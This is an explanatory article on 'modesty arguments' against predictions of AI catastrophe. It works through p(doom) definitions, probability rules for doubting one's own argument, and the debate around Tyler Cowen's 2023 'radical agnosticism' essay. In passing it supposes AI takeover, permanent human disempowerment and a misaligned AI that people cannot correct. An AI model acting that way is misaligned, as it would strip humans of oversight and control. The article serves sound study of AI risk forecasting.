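# Modesty arguments against predictions of AI catastrophe

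## What a modesty argument is

A modesty argument is an argument that people should discount a prediction because of its holder's limits, other people's disagreement or the effects of believing it, rather than because of a flaw in the reasons behind it. Such arguments are prominent in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some researchers think that outcome is close to certain, others think it is nearly impossible, and many fall somewhere in between. Much of their dispute is about the technical questions of how capable AI systems will become and whether engineers can make them pursue the goals people intend. Modesty arguments instead concern how much confidence anyone can justifiably place in a prediction of catastrophe.

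### Three replies to one prediction

Suppose that Ruth, a software engineer, tells three colleagues that AI will probably destroy or disempower humanity within her lifetime, and explains why she thinks so. Tom replies that nobody can know what a technology will do decades from now. Leila replies that most experts disagree. Piotr replies that such talk is harmful because it frightens people and distracts them from the problems AI already causes. All three may be right, but none of them has addressed Ruth's reasons.

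Ruth has made a contingent prediction, meaning that the facts could make it true or false and logic alone cannot settle which. A contingent claim can still be nearly certain, like the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow. AI systems could take control or remain useful tools without any contradiction, and the outcome depends on how the systems work, what people build and how governments respond. A good reply to Ruth therefore needs some connection to those facts, and her colleagues have left the connection unstated. Writing out their replies as premises and a conclusion makes it visible.

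Tom's reply is the argument from uncertainty:

1. Nobody can predict what advanced AI will do.
2. *Unstated:* when nobody can predict what a technology will do, it probably will not cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore AI probably will not cause a catastrophe.

Without line 2, the conclusion does not follow from the premise. The blogger Scott Alexander named this form of the argument the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen. Line 2 repairs the logic, but Tom then has to defend it. The probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe add up to 1, so ignorance cannot lower both. Tom needs a reason to think that catastrophes are rare among the things nobody can predict. He may well have one, but it would be evidence about how often catastrophes happen, which his ignorance does not supply.

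Leila's reply is the argument from disagreement:

1. Most experts think an AI catastrophe unlikely.
2. *Unstated:* on this question the experts' judgement is more reliable than Ruth's, even allowing for the reasons she has given.
3. Therefore a catastrophe is less likely than Ruth thinks.

Here the missing premise is often true. A patient who disagrees with nine cardiologists about a heart valve should usually defer to them. Whether the premise is true in Ruth's case depends on whether the experts have considered her reasons, and on whether people who are good at building AI systems are also good at forecasting their effects. The name "modesty argument" comes from the philosophy of disagreement, where philosophers ask how far people should move even toward the view of an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and reliable on the question as they are.

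Piotr's reply is the argument from harm:

1. Predictions of AI catastrophe do harm.
2. *Unstated:* a claim that does harm when people believe it is less likely to be true.
3. Therefore a catastrophe is less likely than Ruth thinks.

Line 2 is false as a general rule, since a cancer diagnosis can ruin a patient's year and still be correct. Piotr's first line much more easily supports the conclusion that people should make such predictions less often or more carefully. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a widespread version that they call the Distraction Argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion and turns legislators toward the future, and that these effects distract from present harms. Its conclusion, that the talk distracts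 from present harms, does not make a catastrophe any less likely. Swoboda and colleagues also doubted the premises. They found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the rise in investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply, and they pointed out that more money could pay for work on both present and future problems.

Harm can bear on truth in one indirect way, because people who profit from the warnings they issue are less reliable sources. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, has made this kind of criticism of people who invest heavily in AI companies while warning of AI's dangers. This criticism weakens the case for believing in the danger on those people's word, but it doesn't affect arguments that listeners can check for themselves.

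### What p(doom) measures

Ruth's "probably" expresses a credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the AI debate, a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is called p(doom). In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) collected figures ranging from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warned against comparing the figures closely, because many people give no time limit, "doom" means different things to different people, and the figures are sensitive to assumptions about how AI will develop. There is no standard method for arriving at a p(doom).

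Definitions of the catastrophe differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilization. Under permanent disempowerment, they may live in material comfort but have no meaningful influence over civilization's course and no realistic way to regain it. Each outcome needs its own argument, because evidence that AI could do severe damage is far from enough to show that it could kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve "existential risk" for extinction because, they say, public discussion mostly concerns extinction, although they note that the philosopher Toby Ord also uses the term for collapse and unrecoverable dystopias.

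Even "loss of control" is less clear than it sounds. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) observed that nobody ever decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states should arise, so there is a fairly strong sense in which humanity has never controlled its future. He suggested more precise versions of the worry, such as that even the most powerful individuals might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to take control for the first time.

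These differences change the numbers a great deal. Grey and Segerie list the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, which is his 2023 credence that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of most humans dying because of a takeover at 11%. Any of the three could be reported as his p(doom). A comment under Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines two people who both think disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely. One gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, the other gives 5%, meaning extinction, and they conclude that they disagree.

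Time limits and conditions matter as much. King lists the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the same within 80 to 200 years, and the probability of death soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs about as well as a person across most tasks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a formula that makes the conditions explicit:

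p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a stated time, p₂ that it takes over if it arrives, p₃ that it is then misaligned with human interests, and p₄ that people cannot correct it even though it is well aligned. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22. Someone who takes the arrival of transformative AI for granted will drop p₁ and report 0.275 without disagreeing on substance.

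Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, makes a more basic objection in a thread reproduced as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He wrote that we want the probability of doom given some course of action, and that he would rather ask people which minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A single figure combines someone's view of the danger with their view of what people will do about it. Two people can both put the probability of doom at 20%, one because she thinks the danger is slight, the other because he thinks it is grave but expects governments to act in time.

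### Doubting one's own argument

Ruth reached her number by taking an inside view, which means reasoning from the mechanism of the case itself. An outside view sets the mechanism aside and starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of similar past cases, called the reference class. The result depends mostly on which class someone picks. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so a person who classes AI as an invention will start with a very low probability of catastrophe. Many animal species have died out after a more capable species moved into their territory, so a person who classes AI as a competitor will start much higher. One commenter on the LessWrong post *i believe some ai doomers are overconfident* noted that whole species and ecosystems have vanished many times, and found it hard to tell long in advance which reference class AI would belong to.

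A sensible person combines the two views. She has an argument, she knows that the argument may be wrong, and she has some idea of what she would think without it. Let D be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so

P(D) = P(D and A) + P(D and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(D and A) equals P(D|A) × P(A), where P(D|A) means the probability of D given A. The same holds for the other term. Hence

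P(D) = P(D|A) P(A) + P(D|not A) P(not A).

P(D|A) is the probability of the outcome according to the argument, and P(A) is how much one trusts the argument. P(D|not A), the fallback estimate, is the probability one would give the outcome if the argument turned out to be worthless. It is seldom zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and there may be other arguments for the same conclusion.

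Suppose that Ruth's argument yields 0.9 and that, after listening to Tom, she gives it only an even chance of being sound. Her credence now depends on her fallback, which neither of them has mentioned. The rule gives 0.45 + 0.005 = 0.455 if her fallback is 0.01, and 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if it is 0.5.

The rule applies equally to people who think the danger negligible. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a probability of 0.001, and the sceptic trusts the argument at 0.9, which is high for an argument about an unprecedented technology. With a fallback of 0.1, the credence comes to 0.0009 + 0.01, or about 0.011. That is about eleven times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the argument is wrong.

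| Figure from the argument | Trust in the argument | Fallback | Resulting credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A rearrangement of the formula makes the pattern plain:

P(D) − P(D|A) = P(not A) × [P(D|not A) − P(D|A)].

The change in credence equals the amount of doubt multiplied by the distance from the argument's figure to the fallback. Doubt therefore moves an estimate toward the fallback, whether that is lower or higher, and has no effect if the two are equal. Tom's appeal to uncertainty can reduce Ruth's trust in her argument, but it doesn't give her a fallback. The opinion of Leila's experts can do both, because it is a reason for doubt and also a possible fallback. Piotr's harms affect neither the amount of doubt nor the distance to the fallback.

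The formula also limits how much modesty can lower a credence. Even with a fallback of zero, someone who gives an argument for 0.9 a 0.5 chance of being sound is left with a credence of 0.45. To bring Ruth below 0.01, Tom would have to persuade her that her argument has at most about a 1 in 90 chance of being sound. He would need to be very confident of that himself, and general remarks about how little anyone knows cannot justify that confidence.

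People still disagree about which prior, or credence before seeing the evidence, to fall back on. Garfinkel had the impression that some people start not far from 50% and ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if they needed evidence to lower the number. Others, himself included, start low and want arguments for going higher. Since it is unclear how to set such a prior, Garfinkel found it unsurprising that estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely.

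Garfinkel also described how a person can reasonably worry about AI while expecting to worry less later. He suggested that on first hearing of a possible threat to human survival, a credence on the order of 10% may be reasonable, with about a 90% chance that greater clarity would lower it. If clarity would lower it to 1% in those cases, it must raise it to 91% in the remaining tenth for the present 10% to be coherent, because 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1. The 10% already accounts for the likely reassurance, so expecting that reassurance is no reason to lower the estimate now. People can use measurements and tested models to narrow their estimates of the risk from climate change, while the case about AI rests largely on analogies and abstract arguments. Garfinkel concluded that the special worry about AI might mostly reflect how hard the risk is to analyse, and could still be perfectly rational.

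### *Probing the Improbable*

The rule was published well before "p(doom)" became a common term. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied it to scientific reports that gave some disaster a tiny probability. Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion. That number is P(D|A), the probability of the disaster if the report's reasoning holds. If the reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it does, the flaw alone contributes one in a million. The overall probability is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

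One in a thousand is a lenient estimate of the chance of scientific error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of the biomedical literature in which 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones do, and plenty of flawed papers survive scrutiny. They break down the probability that a particular argument is sound into the adequacy of the background theory (T), the adequacy of the model that scientists derive from it (M) and the correctness of the calculations (C), so that P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C). They give historical examples of failure in all three. For instance, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

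The paper's test case was particle physics, where some people feared that collisions in an accelerator might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had put one such risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis takes around 30 steps, and a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the analysis is flawed, far more than two in a billion. It did turn out to have a gap, because it counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety when nobody would be alive to record the opposite. The same caution applies to the observation that no invention has yet wiped out humanity. For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, the paper supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand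 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and the paper found no substantive argument for a number that low. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million, so we can't tell from its record which estimate was better.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues accept. It raises the figure in their cases because almost any fallback estimate is higher than one in a billion, but they state that it lowers extremely high estimates. They expect it to have a negligible effect on moderate ones, turning 10% into perhaps 10.001%. That assumes the argument has a very small chance of being flawed, which nobody can claim for an argument about future AI systems. With doubts of 10% or 50%, moderate estimates move a long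 way, as Ruth's did.

They also applied the rule to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the result is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. One complaint is that no one could then safely drop a pencil. They answer that no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so the risk of dropping one balances the risk of not dropping it.

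### Believing less and acting less

"Discounting" a prediction can mean lowering one's credence in it or giving it less weight in a decision, and either can happen without the other. On a simple expected-value calculation, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when P(D) exceeds C/L. If C is a hundredth of L, the threshold is 0.01. Ruth's drop in credence from 0.9 to 0.455 then leaves her decision unchanged, while the sceptic's much smaller rise, from 0.001 to 0.011, reverses theirs.

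*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on uncertain probabilities by pointing to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers had warned NASA against launching. The engineers had firmer figures than people who warn about AI, but the difference is one of degree, since no large statistical trials existed for the shuttle either. Risk managers commonly work with imprecise and contested probabilities that they get from experts, and they have no alternative, because doing nothing is also one of the options. The higher the stakes, the lower the probability needed to justify taking a warning seriously.

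One objection to this principle, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a tiny probability would justify any demand if the threatened loss were large enough. The paper's answer is that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but Tom and Leila dispute them, so the answer works only against someone who has not already reduced her credence in disaster to almost nothing.

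Conversely, a person can hold a credence of 0.2 and think that a government should give the figure little weight, because nobody can check it, or because equally competent people hold 0.001 and the government answers to all of them. That position needs a premise about how institutions ought to decide, which no discovery about AI systems would supply. Piotr's complaint also belongs here, because the harm a prediction does is a reason against repeating it or acting on it. That harm counts on the side of C, and if it is large enough it can justify keeping quiet about something true. Ruth could agree with Piotr completely, stop raising the subject at lunch, and keep the same credence.

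## Tyler Cowen's radical agnosticism, 2023

Tom's argument from uncertainty has a famous counterpart in Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Cowen, who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, published it in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued for one view about what people should believe and another about what they should do. The two views have different premises, and his critics made much stronger objections to one than to the other.

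### The printing press and the plunge

Cowen observes that nearly all living Americans have known only relative safety and slow technological change. He expects AI to end the slow change, and he compares it with the printing press. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and played a part in Europe's wars of religion. Cowen thinks nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of what was coming, and neither did the people who first used fire and fossil fuels. In his view, people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such a technology, but not the medium-term or longer-term ones. He therefore sees no point in arguing on the terms of someone who puts a high probability on an AI catastrophe. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

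With its steps written out, the argument about belief is:

1. Nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radically new technology.
2. When nobody can predict the effects, every specific scenario is unlikely.
3. An existential catastrophe caused by AI is a specific scenario.
4. Therefore an existential catastrophe caused by AI is unlikely.

Cowen also explains how intelligent people come to think otherwise. He argues that destroying something is easier than creating it, so it is easy to tell a story in which everything ends and hard to describe how a whole society would hold together. People who reason about the future from a blank slate therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, and fall for what he calls an illusion of predictability.

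If Cowen is right that long study biases people toward alarm, a strong bias would make other people's alarm almost useless as evidence. Suppose long study ended in alarm 90% of the time when a danger was real and only 20% of the time when it wasn't. An onlooker who gave the danger a 10% chance should then raise her estimate to 33% on learning that a careful person had become alarmed. If the bias raised the 20% to 80%, she should raise her estimate only to 11%. The bias gives her no reason to go below 10%, and it matters less to someone who has checked the steps of the argument herself. Long study also doesn't always end in despair. Scott Alexander, who had written about the subject for years, still thought humanity had about a two in three chance of surviving.

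Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" and build AI. He considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and replies that everybody is boarding some plane. In his view, the calm of recent decades is ending whether or not Americans build AI, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option, and people can only ask what they will get in exchange for the disruption. He thinks AI could make intelligence cheap, help against other existential risks and prolong America's lead over China. He also sees no prospect of an international agreement to hold back, given that governments can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

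Cowen considers agnosticism compatible with work on safety. He supports alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because he thinks people improve every technology in this way. He has funded some alignment work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

### Alexander's starship

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accused Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because we don't know what will happen, we will be safe. He then considered three better arguments that Cowen's essay might be making and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody knows what the ship will do, and few people would take that as a reason to feel safe.

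One candidate is that things very rarely kill off humanity, so anyone who claims that something will needs strong evidence, which is unavailable when the outcome is so uncertain. Alexander objects that nobody has a base rate for starships. For AI, the rate depends on the reference class. It is near 0% for major inventions, but near 100% for the dozen or so times a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species, which then replaced it. Cowen gave no reason to prefer either class.

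A base rate is still the best of the candidates, because it can serve as a fallback estimate. Fire and the printing press could supply one, since Cowen thinks both turned out well on balance. But he cites them to show that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do. To take them as reassurance about AI too, he has to predict that AI will resemble them in the respects that matter, which is a forecast about AI's long-term effects.

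Another candidate is a rule that whatever nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander compares it to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors found no study showing that the virus could spread between people and reassured the public that there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. Without proof either way, people have to make a best guess, usually from base rates. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't.

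The remaining possible argument is that the future holds so many possibilities, say a hundred, that extinction can have only a 1% probability. Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant comes closest to this, and some arithmetic shows why it fails.

The starship example is a fair test of any inference from ignorance to safety, but it isn't evidence about AI itself. Someone may reasonably find AI less alarming than a starship, since engineers build AI systems, test them and watch millions of people use them before they build the next ones. Anyone who makes this argument is giving reasons rather than relying on ignorance.

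People were still making the same inference in 2026. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), an Irish Times article, quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes that predictions of AI catastrophe vary widely "because we are clueless". She also thinks the low figures given by superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, are probably closer to the truth. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also says nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, and calls 10% "not unreasonable". Since Véliz and Hinton profess the same ignorance but lean toward very different numbers, each must be relying on something else as well.

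### Counting scenarios

Alexander imagines a list of things that the aliens might do. They might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion. Perhaps they died long ago and the ship is empty. With a hundred entries, of which one is "the aliens kill all humans", equal shares give death a probability of 1%. But nobody handed down the list. The answer depends on how finely its writer has divided each part of it:

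| Way of dividing the outcomes | Outcomes | Fatal outcomes | Resulting probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's hundred stories | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The same list plus a hundred more harmless stories | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| The original list, with ten methods of killing in place of one | 109 | 10 | 9% |
| The aliens kill everyone, or they don't | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten methods of killing and three kinds of harmless visit | 13 | 10 | 77% |

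The aliens are the same in every row. Choosing a row requires knowing which stories are more probable, and anyone who knows that is no longer agnostic.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes a weekly digest of AI news, answered Cowen's essay point by point. He suggested that a true agnostic would consider most possible arrangements of matter, most of which contain nothing that anyone values. Counting this way leads to the opposite conclusion from Cowen's, that catastrophe is nearly certain. But Mowshowitz's list is as arbitrary as the hundred stories, because the future won't be a random draw from all possible arrangements of matter.

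Step 3 of Cowen's argument goes wrong because counting also blurs the difference between one scenario and a class of scenarios. "A laboratory's AI releases an engineered virus in 2031" is a specific scenario, while "AI causes an existential catastrophe" covers every course of events that ends that way. Suppose there are 400 mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of 0.25% and so as distant as Cowen says. If 132 of them end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 33%, the same figure Alexander gives. Similarly, any exact date and cause of a person's death is improbable, although the person will certainly die.

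Alexander closes with his own rule, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different figure is relying on more than uncertainty and needs to make a specific case for it. Philosophers call the general idea, that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities, the principle of indifference. The principle has the same problem that he had just found in the hundred stories.

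AI will kill everyone, leave people alive but permanently without control, or do neither. Each outcome either happens or doesn't, so a totally uncertain person who follows the rule gives each a probability of 50%. But exactly one of the three must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not 150%. Similarly, if she gives 50% to extinction within ten years and 50% to extinction within a hundred, she implies that extinction can't happen in the ninety years between, a strong claim that total uncertainty doesn't support.

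Alexander could reply that a person who sees how these statements exclude one another already knows something, and that his rule covers only sentences as empty as the one about bloxors. This reply would defend the rule, but nobody is that uncertain about AI, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. He didn't use the rule to reach his own estimate, which he credits to having thought about the question a lot. His challenge to Cowen doesn't depend on the rule either, since anyone who calls a catastrophe "distant" has given it a rough probability and should be able to explain how they reached it.

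### When doubt favours the pessimist

Tom assumes that surprises are good news. Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, disputed that assumption in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023) by distinguishing default-success from default-failure situations. In a default-success situation, such as modern aviation, accidents are rare because they usually take several independent failures. In a default-failure situation, accidents are the norm. A new computer program usually fails on its first run, and fails again after the first bug is fixed, because a single remaining bug is enough to crash it. Langosco thinks failure is the default when people try something for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built, and that both conditions apply to AGI.

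The post presents a common argument between two characters. Alice says that nobody knows how to control an AGI smarter than humans or how to persuade people not to build one, and that every plausible scenario she knows of ends in a takeover, so she thinks the probability of catastrophe is high. Bob calls her overconfident, because people are bad at predicting new technologies, and tells her to lower her estimate. Langosco had heard Bob's argument used in a dispute between estimates of 0.5% and about 10%, and in another between 10% and 90%. Since it can be used with any pair of estimates, it can't support any particular one. Langosco thinks that Alice and Bob are equally uncertain about the future and disagree about whether AGI will go well or badly by default. If a company's head of security believes that its system is insecure, being told that she doesn't fully understand the system shouldn't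 reassure her.

Confident predictions of disaster can also be right even when their details are wrong. Langosco gives the example of people who said in February 2020 that Covid had about a 90% chance of being a disaster. They got many details wrong, but those details didn't matter much.

Langosco also claims that a 90% risk isn't much harder to justify than a 10% risk, given that the baseline risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero. This is partly right. From a baseline of one in a million, the evidence must multiply the odds by about 110,000 to reach 10%, and by a further 81 to reach 90%. The first factor is much larger, but a factor of 81 is still hard to justify with arguments that nobody can test directly.

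Like Ord and colleagues, Langosco accepts that doubt lowers very high estimates. The post describes a person whose detailed model of the future gives a 0.99 probability of catastrophe, and who believes that the model is almost certainly wrong. Most ways of being wrong make things worse, since it's a bad sign when safety researchers misjudge what the first AGI will be like. Some would help. For example, regulation might delay AGI by ten years, researchers might learn to read the inner workings of AI systems sooner than expected, or more scientists might take the danger seriously. Each of these is unlikely, but together they might amount to 10%, so the person settles on 0.90.

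Under the rule for doubting one's own argument, this correction depends heavily on the fallback, the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong. If "almost certainly wrong" means that the model has a 10% chance of being right, a final credence of 0.90 requires a fallback of 0.89, because 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.90. With the same model and the same doubts, a fallback of 0.01 gives a final credence of about 0.11. About 0.80 of the 0.90 therefore comes from the belief that things would probably go badly even if the model is wrong.

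A reader who commented under the post could see no way to conclude that failure is the default without assuming the standard model, in which an accident means a superintelligence with a random and unfriendly goal. The sceptics dispute that model. Another reader compared the case to worrying about a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. The worriers discuss how hard the bomb would be to defuse, while the sceptics doubt that anyone can make the chemical or that it would explode.

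The objection succeeds, and it can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 if the standard model is broadly right and 0.01 if it isn't. Surprises within the standard model barely change the 0.9. But someone who gives the model only a 30% chance of being right arrives at 0.27 + 0.007, or about 0.28. Bob's modesty has some force if he applies it to the model and says which part he doubts. Langosco conceded in the discussion that the post shouldn't by itself convince a sceptic, who would need a direct argument that attempts to make AI safe fail by default.

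### Knightian uncertainty

In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's summary a "gross misrepresentation" and listed what it had left out, including China, the fact that AI was "happening anyway", the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can calculate, as with dice, or measure from past frequencies, as with insurance, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing either. If the effects of AI are uncertain in Knight's sense, it is a mistake to ask for their probability, and also a mistake to call any of them unlikely. Cowen can therefore appeal to Knight only if he gives up step 2 of his argument about belief.

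Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was then at OpenAI, gave the idea a more usable form in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). People who follow "inside view norms" report what their model of the world implies, while people who follow "Knightian norms" first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Ngo argues for adjusting because the hardest part of understanding a complicated domain is often knowing which questions to ask. Someone in 1823 who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science two centuries later would have considered every science they could imagine and missed computer science. To decide how much to adjust, Ngo looks at the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long its holder has thought about the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. He treats this as separate from deferring to people who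 disagree, since there would be just as much we don't know if everyone agreed.

Ngo would ideally split a credence into three parts: true, false and unknown. He admits that people, himself included, often count the unknown part as false because they place the burden of proof on the claim. Suppose someone's model gives 20% to catastrophe and 10% to safety and leaves 70% unknown. She will report a 20% chance of catastrophe if the burden of proof is on those who predict it, and 90% if it is on those who promise safety. The evidence is the same, but the choice of who must prove their case changes the figure by 70 points. Ngo calls the habit of counting the unknown part as false unprincipled, and it comes close to explaining why a claim of total ignorance can feel reassuring.

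Some of the uncertainty may also be easier to measure than Cowen allows. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by tying forecasts to objective measures and deadlines, but this doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them. Harford describes a newer project, involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Nobody can yet tell how good those figures are, but experience will help people judge them, as it does with insurers' estimates.

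### Going ahead at any probability

One reader of Ngo's post took Cowen's main point to be that our civilisation depends on an optimistic attitude to Knightian uncertainty and on letting people act on their own judgement, and that it should keep doing what has worked. This is the strongest reading of the essay. It makes agnosticism a norm for action, which doesn't have to imply that catastrophe is unlikely. It combines a general policy of going ahead when nobody can calculate the odds with the claim that holding back isn't a real alternative.

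The general policy doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. A person who has no probabilities needs some other rule for choosing, and different rules give different advice. One cautious rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If refusing to build AI would keep everyone safe, this rule favours refusing. If others will build it anyway, the worst outcome is extinction either way, and the rule favours neither. Ngo himself thinks that Knightian uncertainty rarely affects decisions, because people can't plan around possibilities they can't conceive of. He thinks the best strategy is usually the one that people's actual models support, and those are the models Cowen wanted his readers to put aside.

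The claim that holding back isn't a real alternative is much stronger, and Mowshowitz's reply shows why. He supposed, without endorsing the numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of dying out if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first. Given those numbers, an American who believed AGI was terribly dangerous could still choose to build it quickly.

His example needs one more number, the chance that restraint works. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if America goes ahead, q the probability if America holds back and others don't, and s the probability if everyone holds back. If an attempt at restraint succeeds with probability r, the danger after trying is rs + (1 − r)q, which is below p when

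r > (q − p) / (q − s).

Suppose the danger is 0.5 if no one tries for restraint (p), 0.75 if restraint is tried and fails (q), and 0.1 if it succeeds (s). Trying is then safer if it has more than a 38% chance of success. Dividing all three dangers by ten leaves that threshold unchanged, so on this point Cowen doesn't need a low p(doom).

Cowen does need an estimate of the danger if delay is itself harmful, and he thinks the harm is large. Suppose that waiting forgoes benefits worth 2% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The numerator becomes q − p + 0.02, and the threshold rises to about 42% in the more dangerous case and 69% in the less dangerous one. The case for taking the plunge is stronger when the danger is smaller, so the choice depends on the estimate that agnosticism was supposed to make unnecessary.

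The argument also depends on a forecast that restraint is nearly hopeless. In *Thursday assorted links* Cowen defended that forecast with facts about the present, noting that chatbots were popular and cheap to run, several institutions already had the technology, and officials in Washington weren't alarmed. He also wrote that America's Chips Act was unlikely to change China's "medium-term trajectory", three days after he had denied that anyone could predict even the medium-term outcomes of radical technological change. He could answer that he knows more about governments than anyone knows about AGI, but what governments do about AI will depend partly on what AI does, and a serious accident could change their minds.

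Alexander's second answer to Cowen, which Mowshowitz (2023) summarises in *AI #6: Agents of Change*, was that the danger of building a highly capable AI and the difficulty of preventing it are separate questions. He compared this to climate change, where China's refusal to stop burning coal would be a real obstacle but wouldn't change how much a given amount of carbon warms the planet. People kept trying despite the obstacle and achieved a good deal. Mowshowitz added that they were lucky, since solar, wind and nuclear power turned out to be fairly competitive on price, and there is no guarantee that safe AI will be.

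The choice between stasis and the plunge also leaves out most of what people proposed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress, agreed with Cowen that no specific scenario deserves much weight, that America must stay ahead of China and that halting AI was unrealistic. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* he still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% within 20 years. He wanted reliable control over AGI for the same reason he wanted it over nuclear weapons, which doesn't depend on a detailed scenario, and he recalled that stray geese nearly set off early-warning systems in the Cold War. He proposed a crash programme of alignment research, and independent monitors to test powerful models before release. The blog post *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* starts from agnosticism about every specific danger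 and similarly recommends understanding the technology as deeply as possible and building institutions that can respond well to unforeseen events.

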